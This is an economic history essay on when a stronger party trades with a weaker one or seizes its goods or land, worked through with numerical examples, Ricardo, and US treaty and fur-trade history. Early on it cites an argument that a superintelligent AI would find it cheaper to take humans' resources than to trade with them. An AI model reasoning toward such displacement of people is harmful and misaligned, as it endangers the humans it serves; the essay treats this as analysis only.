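# Gains from Trade and Gains from Taking in Colonial Encounters

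## What comparative advantage proves and what it assumes

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. A party has a comparative advantage in a good when its opportunity cost, meaning what it must give up to make the good, is lower than the other party's. The English economist David Ricardo published the best-known statement of the idea in 1817, and economists have used it to argue for free trade ever since. Because the principle applies even to very unequal partners, it raises the question of whether the gains from trade give a much stronger party a reason not to rob a weaker one. Colonial history is a natural place to look for an answer because Europeans overseas met many peoples they could trade with but could also overpower.

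That history includes three broad kinds of encounter. At a trading post, a small number of newcomers, usually on a coast or a river, bought furs, spices or cloth from people who kept their land and ran their own production. Where conquerors ruled a working population, they left most people in place and took part of what they grew, mined or wove through tribute, taxes or forced labour. In a settler colony, the newcomers wanted the land itself and brought their own labour to work it. Real colonies often mixed these kinds or passed from one to another, but the kinds differ in what the newcomers needed from the people already there. Traders needed their willing cooperation, rulers needed their labour whether or not they gave it willingly, and settlers often needed only to have them off the land.

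### Ricardo's cloth and wine

Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, built his case on four numbers. England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth, and would need 120 to make the wine it wants. Portugal could make the same wine with 80 men and the same cloth with 90, so it needs fewer men than England for either good.

If the two countries swap the cloth for the wine, England gives up the work of 100 men and gets wine that would have taken 120 of its own, so it saves the labour of 20. Portugal gives up the work of 80 men and gets cloth that would have taken 90, so it saves the labour of 10. Portugal is right to import cloth from a country that is worse at making it, because its own men are better employed making wine.

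Both countries can gain from trade in this example because their labour ratios differ. In England the wine takes 1.2 times as much labour as the cloth (120 against 100), while in Portugal it takes about 0.89 times as much (80 against 90). Any rate of exchange between those two ratios leaves both countries better off than they would be with no contact, and economists call this improvement the gains from trade. If the two ratios were equal, neither country could gain, however large the gap in overall skill.

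Ricardo openly assumed "perfectly free commerce" and capital that mostly stays at home. If capital moved freely, he observed, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would do better to have both the cloth and the wine made in Portugal, with English capital and labour moving there to make the cloth. This movement was limited because owners feared for capital outside their immediate control, and people disliked leaving home to live under a strange government and new laws.

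Ricardo was thinking of a peaceful move to Portugal. A colony weakens both of these checks because the emigrant takes his own government and laws with him. Once English workers can go and farm the better land themselves, England has less need to buy from the people who farmed it before. So the pattern of trade in Ricardo's example depends partly on people staying in their own countries, which colonists by definition did not do.

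### Hot dogs and buns

A more recent example has numbers that are easier to extend. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues against the hope that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would leave people their sunlight because they could pay for it. It imagines two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for each batch.

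Alone, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, 26 in all. Sylvania spends 30 and 20, which makes 50.

Suppose instead that Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and exchanges them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Freedonia now makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, a total of 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Both countries eat the same amount of each food as before, but Freedonia works one hour less and Sylvania works five hours less.

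The opportunity costs explain it. A hot dog takes a Freedonian 36 minutes and a bun 16, so each hot dog costs Freedonia 2.25 buns. In Sylvania a hot dog takes 60 minutes and a bun 40, so each hot dog costs 1.5 buns. Both sides gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns, and the price in the example is 2. A Macmillan textbook chapter finds the same kind of range for two castaways, Tom and Hank, who trade fish for coconuts, and adds that one man or the other "would certainly reject" terms outside it. The range exists only because each man can refuse the trade and go back to his own fishing.

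### When Freedonia does not pay

Suppose Freedonia takes the 15 hot dogs from Sylvania and gives nothing in return. It bakes its own 30 buns in 8 hours and makes the other 15 hot dogs in 9, for a total of 17 hours. Sylvania still wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, so it now has to make 45 hot dogs and bake its own buns, which takes 65 hours.

| | Freedonia's hours | Sylvania's hours |
|---|---|---|
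| No contact | 26 | 50 |
| 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |
| Freedonia takes 15 hot dogs | 17, plus the cost of force | 65 |

Freedonia gains one hour by trading. It gains nine hours by taking, minus the time it spends seizing and keeping the hot dogs. Taking therefore beats trading whenever force requires less than eight hours, the time Freedonia would have spent baking the 30 buns.

The match holds for other numbers too. Let V be the value of the goods to the stronger party, P the price it would pay and F the cost of taking them by force. The stronger party gains V − P by trading and V − F by taking, so it does better by taking whenever F is less than P, whatever the value of V. Ricardo's theorem establishes that a price exists at which both buyer and seller gain. It does not establish whether F is greater than P, so it cannot be used to predict whether Freedonia will trade for the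 goods or take them by force.

A better price for Sylvania makes robbery more tempting to Freedonia. At the lowest price Sylvania would accept, 1.5 buns per hot dog, Freedonia can buy 15 hot dogs with 6 hours of baking, so force is worth using only if it takes less than 6 hours of work. At 2 buns, the threshold rises to 8 hours. A robber also has no reason to stop at 15 hot dogs, which is only the amount traded. Robbery wastes labor, since the two countries together work 82 hours under robbery and 70 under trade to produce the same food, not counting the fighting. Freedonia still prefers robbery because Sylvania does the extra work.

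Economists argue that theft is wasteful, and Russell Roberts's *Treasure Island* illustrates the argument clearly with a story about two shipwrecked couples. In a day, each of the Palmers can catch two fish or carry two shells of water, and each of the Fishers can catch six fish or carry three shells. The Palmers are going hungry and consider stealing fish. One of them recalls a professor's argument that theft reduces total output, because people spend effort on fences, locks and guns, and nobody bothers to make a fishing net that a neighbour will only steal. The Palmers trade water for fish instead. They end up with four fish a day instead of two, and the Fishers end up with eight instead of six.

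This is a good argument against living in a world full of thieves, but a poor one against being the strongest thief, who may end up with more even if theft shrinks the total. The Palmers drop the idea of plunder because the Fishers are bigger and stronger, but nobody in the story asks what the Fishers could do with that strength. If the Fishers took two shells of water a day, they could both fish and keep all twelve fish, instead of the eight that trade leaves them. Roberts includes a short trial of this arrangement, presented as a gift. To win the Fishers over, the Palmers leave them two shells of water each evening, and by the third evening the Palmers are weak with hunger. The Fishers then start giving fish in return. A robber who wanted the water to keep coming would also have had to leave the Palmers something to eat, though not necessarily the four fish they get by trading.

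### What the theorem takes for granted

The hot dog arithmetic is correct, but it guarantees a gain to both countries only under certain conditions. The textbook seldom states these conditions because they mostly hold between two modern trading nations.

1. Both parties may refuse. If Sylvania cannot say no, the price can fall below 1.5 buns, and Sylvania can end up working more than the 50 hours it worked alone. Goods still move in both directions, and an onlooker would still call it trade.

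2. What each party holds is secure. A party's outside option is what it gets if it refuses a deal, and in the textbook this means being left alone with everything it owns. For Sylvania that is worth 50 hours. If the real alternative to a deal is robbery, the outside option is 65 hours, and almost any offer improves on it.

3. The workers go on existing. The model starts with a population in each country and asks only how it should divide its time. It has no entry for what it costs to keep these people alive, and no possibility that there might be fewer of them next year. Yudkowsky singles this out as the oversimplification on which the arithmetic depends. Drop it, and the stronger party has one more option to price, which is to do without the others altogether.

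4. The land and food that sustain the weaker party have no better use. The most that Freedonia can gain from trade, at the very lowest price Sylvania would freely accept, is 4 hours (it gives 30 buns for 20 hot dogs, and works 22 hours where it used to work 26). Suppose that Sylvania's fields, worked by Freedonians, would save Freedonia 10 hours over the same period. No free exchange of hot dogs can match that. Yudkowsky applies the point to Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the ground they lived on. Freedonia might of course offer to buy the fields, and if they are worth more to it than to Sylvania, there is a price that suits both. But then the old comparison returns with a much larger P, because a people who sell the land they live on need to be paid enough to live somewhere else.

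5. Dealing is cheap. Interpreters, convoys, credit and protection against fraud all cost something. If they cost Freedonia more than those same 4 hours, it will not trade freely with Sylvania on any terms. Smaller costs still tilt the choice, since Freedonia saves them along with the price when it takes what it wants.

These conditions can fail separately. At a trading post whose hosts outnumber the newcomers, the first two may hold well enough, but the fifth may not. Under colonial rule over a working population, the first two fail, while the third holds to some degree because the rulers live off the workers. In a settler colony, the fourth condition is decisive.

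### Why there is no floor under wages

Unless two parties face exactly the same opportunity costs, each has a comparative advantage in something. People sometimes conclude from this that there will always be work for everyone, but comparative advantage does not guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on.

A Sylvanian makes one hot dog in an hour. Freedonia could make it in 36 minutes, so the most it will give for an hour of Sylvanian labour is 36 minutes of its own. This ceiling does not depend on the worker's subsistence (the food and other resources that she needs to stay alive). Suppose that, for each hour she works, she needs the crop of a plot of land that Freedonia could use in another way to save itself 40 minutes. Then whoever controls the plot does at least 4 minutes better with her gone, even though she still has a comparative advantage in hot dogs.

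Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which went to glue factories after cars arrived. A horse's work was presumably still worth some price, but that price was often too low to pay for its hay.

The effect on the weaker party depends on how the stronger party gets stronger. If Freedonians become ten times faster at everything, a Sylvanian hour is worth at most 3.6 Freedonian minutes, but the Sylvanian can still buy as much food as before if food has also become ten times cheaper. The danger arises when something the weaker party needs does not become ten times more plentiful. Horses, for example, need hay, and hay needs land. A party that has found better uses for land can outbid horses for their pasture, even if it is still willing to hire them at what they are worth.

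A Sylvanian can turn down every offer and go on feeding herself as she did before the Freedonians arrived, provided she owns her plot and other people respect her ownership. A horse has no such protection because it does not own its pasture. Her title to the land, the second assumption on the list, is therefore what protects her from a wage below subsistence, and the theorem assumes this title but cannot provide it.

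### Threats and third parties

Even when both sides are free to refuse, the theorem gives only a range of possible prices. Dynomight, in *comparative advantage and when to blow up your island*, considers two islanders who gather coconuts and bananas and must agree on a rate of exchange. One of them needs twice as long to gather a banana as a coconut, so he will never sell a coconut for less than half a banana, though he would gladly take four. His partner wants to pay as little as possible. No simple formula determines the price they will agree on, so each has a motive to bargain strategically, for example by hiding how fast they work or pretending to be clumsier than they are.

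The hot dog example shows how this helps. If Freedonians worked slowly whenever a Sylvanian was watching, and took 20 minutes to make a bun instead of the 16 they need, they would seem to give up only 1.8 buns for each hot dog they made. Sylvania would then think it hopeless to ask for 2 buns per hot dog.

The threat in the title goes further. An islander who convinces his partner that he will wreck his own island unless he gets a better rate puts the partner's whole gain from trade at risk, and the partner may accept a worse rate to keep part of that gain. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the islander, but one reader remarks in reply to the essay that the rate within the range matters so much that it can make sense to risk the entire trade for a better one.

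Dynomight's islander threatens his own island, but a colonial power could threaten somebody else's, which would shift the range of terms both sides would accept as well as the bargaining within it. Suppose Freedonia can credibly threaten to seize 15 hot dogs every time, which would leave Sylvania working 65 hours. Sylvania might then offer 29 hot dogs for 30 buns. Freedonia would work about 16 and a half hours, slightly less than the 17 it works as a robber, and wouldn't have to carry out the raid. Sylvania would work 59 hours instead of 65. Both sides prefer this exchange to the robbery, and both specialise as Ricardo would advise, but Sylvania works 9 hours more than if it had never met Freedonia.

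Comparative advantage still operates under coercion. The blogger johnswentworth argues this in *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, where he treats it as a principle about efficient production, whoever ends up with the product. A dictator who owns every industry on an archipelago and trades with nobody would still use it to decide which subjects should grow bananas and which should work in construction. A government that controls a river can charge inland farmers a punishing price for the salt they need to preserve food, but it makes a profit only because salt is cheaper to produce somewhere else than on the farms. His grimmest example is the Atlantic slave trade. Kidnapping might have been profitable anywhere, but shipping the captives across an ocean was profitable because the Americas had more land and fewer people to work it, which made labour worth more there. Comparative advantage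 therefore helps to explain the route, though the captives gained nothing from it.

A third country can make one trading partner better off and the other worse off. Suppose it offers Freedonia 15 hot dogs for 28 buns, when Sylvania had been charging 30. Unless Sylvania matches the price, it loses its customer and goes back to working 50 hours, or more if its bakers have forgotten how to make buns. In the discussion under his essay, johnswentworth grants that a new trade route can leave somebody with less, but he argues that total production can still rise and that transfers of wealth could then make up the loss. Such transfers are possible, but the theorem doesn't imply that the winners will make them.

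Threats are weaker, however, when there are more possible trading partners. The same discussion of Dynomight's islands includes the point that a lone bully would fail if there were a dozen islands. Several sellers would have to band together to force up a price, and a single defector would undo them. How far this helps depends on how easily a party can switch partners. In another reader's example, a ton of bananas would fetch $100 in an open market, but selling to anyone except the nearest buyer costs $8. The nearest buyer can refuse to pay more than $95, because the seller would clear only $92 elsewhere. Once everyone knows that $95 is the going rate, the seller's alternative is worth $87, and next year the buyer can hold out for $90. People who live near one trading post and far from the next are in much the same position as this seller.

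Rival buyers therefore help the weaker party as long as everyone keeps buying. But competition raises P, and force is cheaper than trade whenever F is less than P. A second customer who bids up the price of Sylvania's hot dogs also gives Freedonia more reason to seize them, unless the newcomer also raises the cost of seizing them, for instance by selling the Sylvanians guns.

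## How a stronger party chooses between paying and seizing

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species of creatures that live among humans and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice in the proper sense. They could have no property against us and would hold their possessions only by our permission.

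This follows from Hume's belief that rules of property exist only because they are useful. Most people gain by respecting their neighbours' goods because their neighbours respect theirs in return. If goods were unlimited, nobody would need such rules, and after a shipwreck people may seize whatever keeps them alive. A party that can take what it likes without suffering for it has no use for the rules either.

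Hume writes that humans plainly stand in this relation to animals, but he says only that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing", and that Europeans threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He does not claim that the Indians really were powerless, and if they had been, his own argument would still have required Europeans to treat them gently. Hume took it for granted that Europeans were civilised and Indians barbarous, but he did not endorse what the Europeans did.

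He also thought that trade could extend justice beyond a single society. When separate societies deal with each other for mutual advantage, each gradually learns to apply its rules of justice to the other. But they learn this because the rules are useful to them, so a people whom the stronger side can easily do without is protected least.

Hume describes the powerless as having only the goodwill of others to rely on, and one can accept this description while rejecting his view of what we owe them. Few colonised peoples were quite so helpless. Most could inflict some losses on a conqueror, so the stronger party had to judge whether the gains from conquest would outweigh them.

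### Land as an investment

The hot dog example compared force and price for a single exchange. Land and trading relationships both produce income every year, so a party choosing between them has to compare the two streams. It gains more by seizing when the present value of what it seizes, minus the cost of seizing and holding it, exceeds the present value of continued trade.

Present value depends on the discount rate, which measures how much less a party values a gain because it comes later. At 5%, a gain of 105 next year is worth 100 today. The present value of a yearly gain that never ends is the gain divided by the rate, so 5 a year forever is worth 100.

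In a hypothetical example, newcomers earn 5 a year by trading with the people who own a piece of land. They would earn 12 a year by farming the land themselves, but conquest would cost 80 and end the trade.

| Discount rate | Value of trade | Value of the land | Land less the cost of conquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 240 | 160 |
| 10% | 50 | 120 | 40 |

Seizing the land is worth 160 and trading 100 at a discount rate of 5%, but at 10% seizing is worth only 40 and trading 50. Conquest costs the newcomers 80 and brings in an extra 7 a year, a return of 8.75%, so they do better by seizing the land if their discount rate is below 8.75% and by trading if it is above. In this example, more patient newcomers have more reason to seize the land because the cost of conquest comes at once and the extra income arrives slowly.

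The familiar argument that patience makes people honest, because a robber loses all his victim's future business, works when the robber can use the prize only once. Suppose the newcomers could raid a storehouse for goods worth 90, at a cost of 30, and lose the trade forever. The raid is worth 60 at any discount rate. Patient newcomers, who value the trade at 100, would leave the storehouse alone, while impatient ones, who value it at 50, would rob it. Land is different because it keeps producing income for whoever seizes it, and in the example it produces more than the trade did.

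Small changes to the numbers can reverse the choice. If the newcomers need a garrison that costs 3 a year, the land brings in only 9 a year after that expense, and at 5% taking is worth 100, the same as trade. If instead they might lose the war, and the trade with it, they need at least a 75% chance of victory to make the attempt worthwhile at 5%.

The choice can also change over time. Suppose the newcomers discount at 10% a year and expect the cost of conquest to fall to 40 in ten years, perhaps because more of them will have arrived. Trading for ten years and then seizing the land is worth about 62 to them today, more than trading forever (50) or attacking at once (40). Ten years of peaceful trade is therefore weak evidence that the stronger party has ruled out seizing the land.

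### How hard the weaker side will fight

The cost of conquest depends partly on the people under attack, who decide how hard to resist. Economists model this with a contest success function, a formula that turns what each side spends on fighting into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two such formulas. The older one, which Gordon Tullock introduced, uses the ratio between the two efforts:

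$$p_1 = \frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m + C_2^m}$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two sides' spending, $p_1$ is the first side's chance of winning, and $m$ measures how decisive an advantage in spending is. A side that outspends its enemy two to one wins 59% of the time when $m$ is 0.5, 67% when it is 1, and 89% when it is 3.

With this formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an enemy that spends anything at all. It follows that neither side ever gives up without a fight, and Hirshleifer objected that in the real world some do. His alternative depends on the difference between the efforts:

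$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(C_2 - C_1)}}$$

The parameter $k$ plays the same role in the difference formula as $m$ does in the ratio formula. Under the difference formula, a side that offers no resistance keeps a little, which is reasonable because even an unopposed victor has to find the spoils and carry them off. Hirshleifer thought this formula suited wars in which the losers have refuges and the winners have poor information or grow tired, while the ratio formula suited conditions closer to an open battlefield.

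In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and $k$ is 0.04. The side that values it more spends about 66. The other spends nothing and still keeps 6.7% of the prize. If it matched its rival, it would spend 66 on an even chance worth 50. In the ratio formula, with the same two values and $m$ equal to 1, both sides fight. The side that values the prize more spends 64, the other spends 16, and they split the prize 80 to 20.

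In Hirshleifer's example, one side submits because it has much less at stake, even though it is no worse armed. He found that this one-sided submission disappears as the two sides' valuations get closer. People who live on land may well value it as highly as the newcomers who want to farm it, so resisting can be rational even when they are likely to lose.

Poverty can have a similar effect. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders have reason to put a larger share of their effort into fighting than richer ones do, and often improve their relative position. The richer side pulls further ahead only when conflict is decisive enough (a high $m$ in the ratio formula).

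North American colonists knew how much harm such resistance could do. The legal scholar Eric Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), reports that King Philip's War of the 1670s damaged or destroyed more than half the towns of Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. In 1763 the loosely organised attacks known as Pontiac's Uprising killed or captured some 2,000 traders and settlers. Twenty years later, George Washington advised Congress that an Indian war could win only the land the Indians lived on, which the government could buy for less than the war would cost. Henry Knox, his Secretary of War, gave similar advice in 1790.

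### Buying land under threat

Washington was comparing the price of land with the cost of a war, but the prospect of war also affects the price. In the earlier example with a 5% discount rate, owners who get 6 a year from their land and the trade together would value staying put at 120. If they could safely refuse to sell, they would want at least that much. The newcomers could pay up to 140, because the land is worth 240 to them and they would give up trade worth 100. Any price between 120 and 140 would leave both sides better off.

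Now suppose the newcomers threaten conquest, and both sides know that it would succeed and cost the newcomers 80. The threat is credible because conquest is worth more to the newcomers than trade. They will no longer pay more than 80 for the land, and the owners will accept much less than 120, because refusing would mean losing the land and suffering a war as well. If they settle on 50, the newcomers end up with 190 instead of the 160 that conquest would bring, and the owners are 70 worse off than if they had kept the land. The two sides have signed a deed without fighting, but the newcomers have paid for less than half of what the owners gave up and seized the rest.

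Kades argues that much of the United States changed hands in this way. He calls this "efficient expropriation", meaning that colonists and later the federal government chose whatever mixture of payment and pressure cost them least. In 1786 American negotiators told the Shawnees that refusing the terms could mean the destruction of their women and children, although Knox later admitted that the country was in no condition to fight an Indian war. When the Miami asked in 1809 for the price that land fetched among Americans, William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, threatened to put out the council fire. James Gadsden, an American official, wrote that the Seminoles would never have agreed freely to an 1823 treaty, and that they agreed because they believed the government could and would compel them.

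Other methods were less openly violent. Negotiators bribed chiefs and bought land from whichever claimant would sell first. In 1804 the Delawares and the Piankashaws both claimed part of what is now south-western Indiana, and neither wanted to give it up. Once the Delawares agreed to sell, the Piankashaws followed within a fortnight because they feared losing the payments. The Indians could not make buyers compete in the same way. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) the Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could acquire their land, which shut out rival bidders who might have raised the price.

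Kades models the bargaining as a game in which a peaceful transfer of land is worth 10 in total. Each side can be tough or conciliatory, and each cell lists the United States' payoff first.

| | Indians tough | Indians conciliatory |
|---|---|---|
| United States tough | 2, 0 | 9, 1 |
| United States conciliatory | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

If both sides are tough, they go to war, which the United States wins, but the fighting destroys 8 of the 10. A side that gives way to a tough opponent ends up with 1 more than it would get from war. The two stable outcomes are therefore 9 to 1 and 3 to 7, in which one side is tough and the other gives way. Each side wants the other to believe that it will not back down, so bluffs and displays of force were useful even to a government that expected to win any war.

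Violence can also begin before any offer. In the model in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020), settlers first choose a level of violence, which includes threats and settlement that cuts off food or spreads disease. The Indigenous people then choose how hard to resist. Next, the settlers offer compensation, and if the Indigenous people refuse it, the two sides fight for the land. The settlers use violence to lower the compensation they will have to offer. They use more of it when it is a small burden to them, or when resistance is a heavy burden on the Indigenous people. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo question whether consent was possible in many of these land exchanges.

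Their result comes from a model, but Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested a theory of force in negotiation on the treaties. He concluded that the government had used its military superiority to reduce the prices it paid for Indian land.

The legal scholar Felix Cohen defended the purchases in 1947, arguing that the United States had paid for almost all its land, at prices that satisfied the Indians except in a few cases of military duress. By the end of the eighteenth century, it had at least twenty times as many people east of the Mississippi as the Indians did, and an army of veterans, yet it kept buying land. Cohen attributed this to principle. Kades replies that driving the Indians out would still have been very expensive, and Washington's advice supports him. But as long as war cost more than land, either motive would have led the government to buy. What it did when war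 became cheaper is a better test of its motive.

### Why anyone fights

War is so destructive that it is puzzling it happens at all. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that under very broad conditions, both sides would prefer some settlement to a costly and risky fight. He found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one.

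Private information is one reason a stronger party may end up fighting when it could have paid. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and each has a reason to misrepresent them. Suppose the newcomers cannot tell whether the owners of the land would settle for 20 or hold out for 60, and that a war with the tougher owners would cost the newcomers 120. If the newcomers think there is a 70% chance that the owners would take 20, offering 20 costs them 50 on average, including the cost of war if the owners refuse. That is less than the 60 that would guarantee peace, so they offer 20 and accept a 30% risk of war. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. Tougher owners cannot prevent this by saying they are tough, because weaker ones would say the same.

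Fighting can convey information that talking cannot. Kades observes that one or two colonial victories were usually enough to convince the Indians of a region that they would lose more than they gained from war. Europeans also tried to convince them without fighting, by taking Indians across the Atlantic to see how many Europeans there were and what technology they had, then sending them home to describe it.

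Fearon's other reason is that a side may be unable to commit itself to a bargain. Land is awkward to bargain over because a people who give some up may be weaker in the next negotiation. The buyers can promise not to come back for more, but they cannot guarantee it. Before their war with the English in 1637, the Pequots warned the neighbouring Narragansetts that the English would in time take their country if nobody checked English growth. A people who expect this may do better to fight while they are still strong, even if the current offer is fair.

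### Raid or trade

In *Raid or Trade* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney applied this kind of reasoning to the history of relations between Indians and whites in the United States. The International Center for Law & Economics' short summary of the article, also titled *Raid or Trade*, sets out the decisions in order. Settlers arrived with royal charters to land that Indian tribes already controlled. Each side had to press its claim or abandon it, and at first the tribes often seem to have given way. If both sides pressed their claims, they had to negotiate or fight.

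Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, restates the choice as a comparison made by each side. Each weighs what it would save by avoiding a war against what negotiation would cost, and allows for any land it expects to win or lose by fighting. The two sides' net gains from negotiating add up to the total surplus. If the total is positive, a deal is possible even when one side would prefer to fight, because the other can pay it not to. The surplus shrinks when fighting would cost either side less, when negotiating would cost more, when the attacker expects to gain more from the land, or when the defender expects to lose less.

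Overconfidence also reduces the surplus. If land is worth 100 to both sides and each expects to win 60% of it by force, their expectations add up to 120, and the surplus shrinks by 20.

Anderson and McChesney compared the number of treaties with the number of battles in each decade. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a summary of the results by John Tierney of the *New York Times*. From 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. After the Army expanded during the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaty-making ended.

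Their main explanation is the standing army that the United States established during its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted Indian land usually had to fight for it themselves or call on a local militia, which gave them a reason to negotiate. Afterward, they could lobby Washington to send federal troops instead. Officers also gained from war, which brought promotions and justified a large army.

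*Raiding and Trading in the American West*, Shawn Regan's essay in The American Conservative, favours the model and adds General Sherman's complaint in 1866 that he could not see how to make a decent excuse for an Indian war. The remark is weak evidence that the army caused the wars that followed.

The argument also has a gap, because a cheaper army should first lower the price of land. Suppose a war would cost the settlers' side 80 and a tribe 40, negotiation would cost each of them 10, and they agree about who would win. Negotiating saves them 100 in total. If a standing army cuts the settlers' cost of war to 10, negotiating still saves 30, so the model predicts a treaty on worse terms for the tribe. War requires some other change as well. If negotiation also becomes harder and costs each side 30, it costs the two sides 10 more in total than fighting.

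Anderson and McChesney thought negotiation was harder in the West. Regan explains that eastern tribes mostly farmed land that their neighbours recognised as theirs, while Plains tribes followed the bison and could not easily enforce a claim to any one place. Kades notes that, according to their article, some western tribes also had no clear leaders, or had leaders who could not hold their warriors to an agreement. The army could also have mattered in a way the arithmetic leaves out, because it let the people who wanted the land pass the cost of fighting to taxpayers elsewhere.

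Other explanations fit the same pattern. Wars may have led to the army, as well as the army leading to wars. Windisch (2018) argues that a disastrous defeat in the Northwest Indian War of the 1790s persuaded Americans to accept a standing army, which they had seen as a threat to liberty. Five of the fourteen campaigns against Indians on the US Army's list of *Named Campaigns* began before the war with Mexico, including a Seminole war that lasted from 1835 to 1842. The Army also shrank for about a decade after 1867, when battles were most frequent, though even a small army spared settlers from raising their own.

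The Plains also differed from the East in other ways. White (1978), in *The Expansion of the Western Sioux*, points out that whites were not necessarily the crucial invaders for most northern and central Plains tribes. Benson describes how horses and guns reached some tribes before others and changed who could profit by fighting whom. Mounted peoples already at war over hunting grounds may have been readier to fight settlers. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo suggest that settlers may also have found it harder to make western peoples dependent on their goods, which would have made compensation less attractive.

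In the East, disease and the loss of game removed much of the need for an army. Kades considers them more important than war, because disease left tribes less able to defend their land and the loss of game gave them less reason to keep it. Early negotiators could also offer land farther west in exchange, but by the 1870s little was left.

Because so much changed at once, the counts of treaties and battles cannot isolate the effect of the army. Kades would expect the shift from treaties to battles if the government had been buying land mainly to save money. The shift is harder for Cohen to explain, since a principle should not weaken when soldiers become cheaper. But much the same shift could have occurred if western land had simply been harder to buy.

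The counts of treaties and battles are also hard to interpret. Congress stopped making treaties with Indian tribes in 1871 but went on making agreements with them under other names, so a count of treaties would miss later bargaining. Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, puts the Army's battles and skirmishes with Indians at more than 1,500, but adds that volunteers and state forces fought an unknown number of others. A count based on Army records would miss the most fighting in the early decades, when settlers and militias did more of it, making those decades look more peaceful than they were.

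Such a tally also gives a skirmish the same weight as a major battle, and it leaves out how much land changed hands and at what price. Above all, it counts every treaty as an alternative to force. Kades calls the choice between raid and trade a false dichotomy because a threat that works perfectly produces a treaty and no battle. The 1830s count as a decade of treaties, although the United States removed the Cherokees from Georgia in that decade.

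## Colonies that kept Indigenous producers in place for their trade

In parts of North America and West Africa, Europeans bought goods from the same peoples for a century or more without taking their land. They had good reason to do so where the goods depended on local people's skill and way of using the land, and where conquest was expensive.

These conditions would change the result in the earlier example of land as an investment, where the newcomers earned 5 a year from trade and could have earned 12 by farming the land themselves. Suppose the ground is too cold to farm, and the newcomers would earn only 2 a year by trapping animals without the owners' help. Seizing the land would then leave them 3 a year worse off, even if the owners gave it up without a fight.

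### Furs on Hudson Bay

The Hudson's Bay Company, an English trading company that Charles II chartered in 1670, worked under conditions close to these. Its charter covered Rupert's Land, the territory in present-day Canada whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay. The company wanted beaver pelts because European hatters made their best felt from the beaver's soft underfur. According to the economic historians Carlos and Lewis, English exports of beaver hats grew from about 69,500 in 1700 to more than 500,000 in 1760.

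The company built posts on the shore of the bay and waited for Indians to bring furs. Past Speaks' *Review of Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2010) explains that the posts depended on a yearly ship for rations and trade goods because the bay was frozen for most of the year. The traders also bought fish and fowl from Indians, and relying on their customers for some of their food left them badly placed to attack them.

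Indigenous hunters were the only people who supplied pelts at the bay, as a review in Commonplace points out. For a time they also added value to beaver skins by wearing them. A year or more of wear removed the stiff outer hairs and made the skins easier to turn into felt. From 1713 to 1726, worn skins sold for an average of 6.6 shillings in London, and freshly dried ones for 5.5. The hunters lost this advantage when hatters adopted a mercury treatment, invented in Europe, that prepared new skins in much the same way. From 1730, worn skins sold for less than fresh ones in almost every year.

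The two sides bartered, keeping accounts in a unit called the made beaver, which was worth one prime beaver pelt. At York Factory, the company's largest post, the official price of a gallon of brandy was 4 made beaver, a yard of cloth 3½ and a blanket 7. A marten skin counted for a third of a made beaver, so a hunter could get a blanket for 7 prime beaver pelts or 21 marten skins. The company encouraged its managers to get better terms than these when they could.

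Their success depended partly on how near the French were. London beaver prices rose sharply in 1723 and mostly stayed higher, but Carlos and Lewis's index of what Indians received for furs at Fort Albany, another of the company's posts, remained close to 70 until 1731. It jumped to 81 in 1732, when the French trader La Vérendrye entered the region. The index for York Factory jumped in 1738, the year he set up a post in its hinterland. Both English posts sold into the same London market, so the different timing suggests that the company paid Indians more of the London price when it had a rival.

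Indigenous traders could also refuse a bad offer because they did not depend entirely on the fur trade. Carlos and Lewis estimate that hunting for food, gathering and other traditional work took up at least 75 to 80% of their labour. In 1740, guns, powder, knives and other producer goods made up 44% of what they bought at York Factory. Kettles, blankets and other household goods made up 9%, tobacco and alcohol 24%, and other luxuries 23%. The alcohol came to at most ten two-ounce drinks a year for each adult in the region. Refusing probably became harder as guns and kettles, at first novelties, became necessities.

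In *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2010), Carlos and Lewis describe Indigenous hunters and the Hudson's Bay Company as equal partners, and conclude that the hunters lived better than most workers in Europe, although they later fell behind. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* describes a less equal relationship. The company paid in credit until the late nineteenth century, so hunters had to spend their earnings at the post where they sold their furs, and in the areas it controlled they had no other buyer. "Equal partners" probably fits the decades of French competition better than the years after 1821, when a merger with its main rival left the company as the region's only buyer until the late 1840s.

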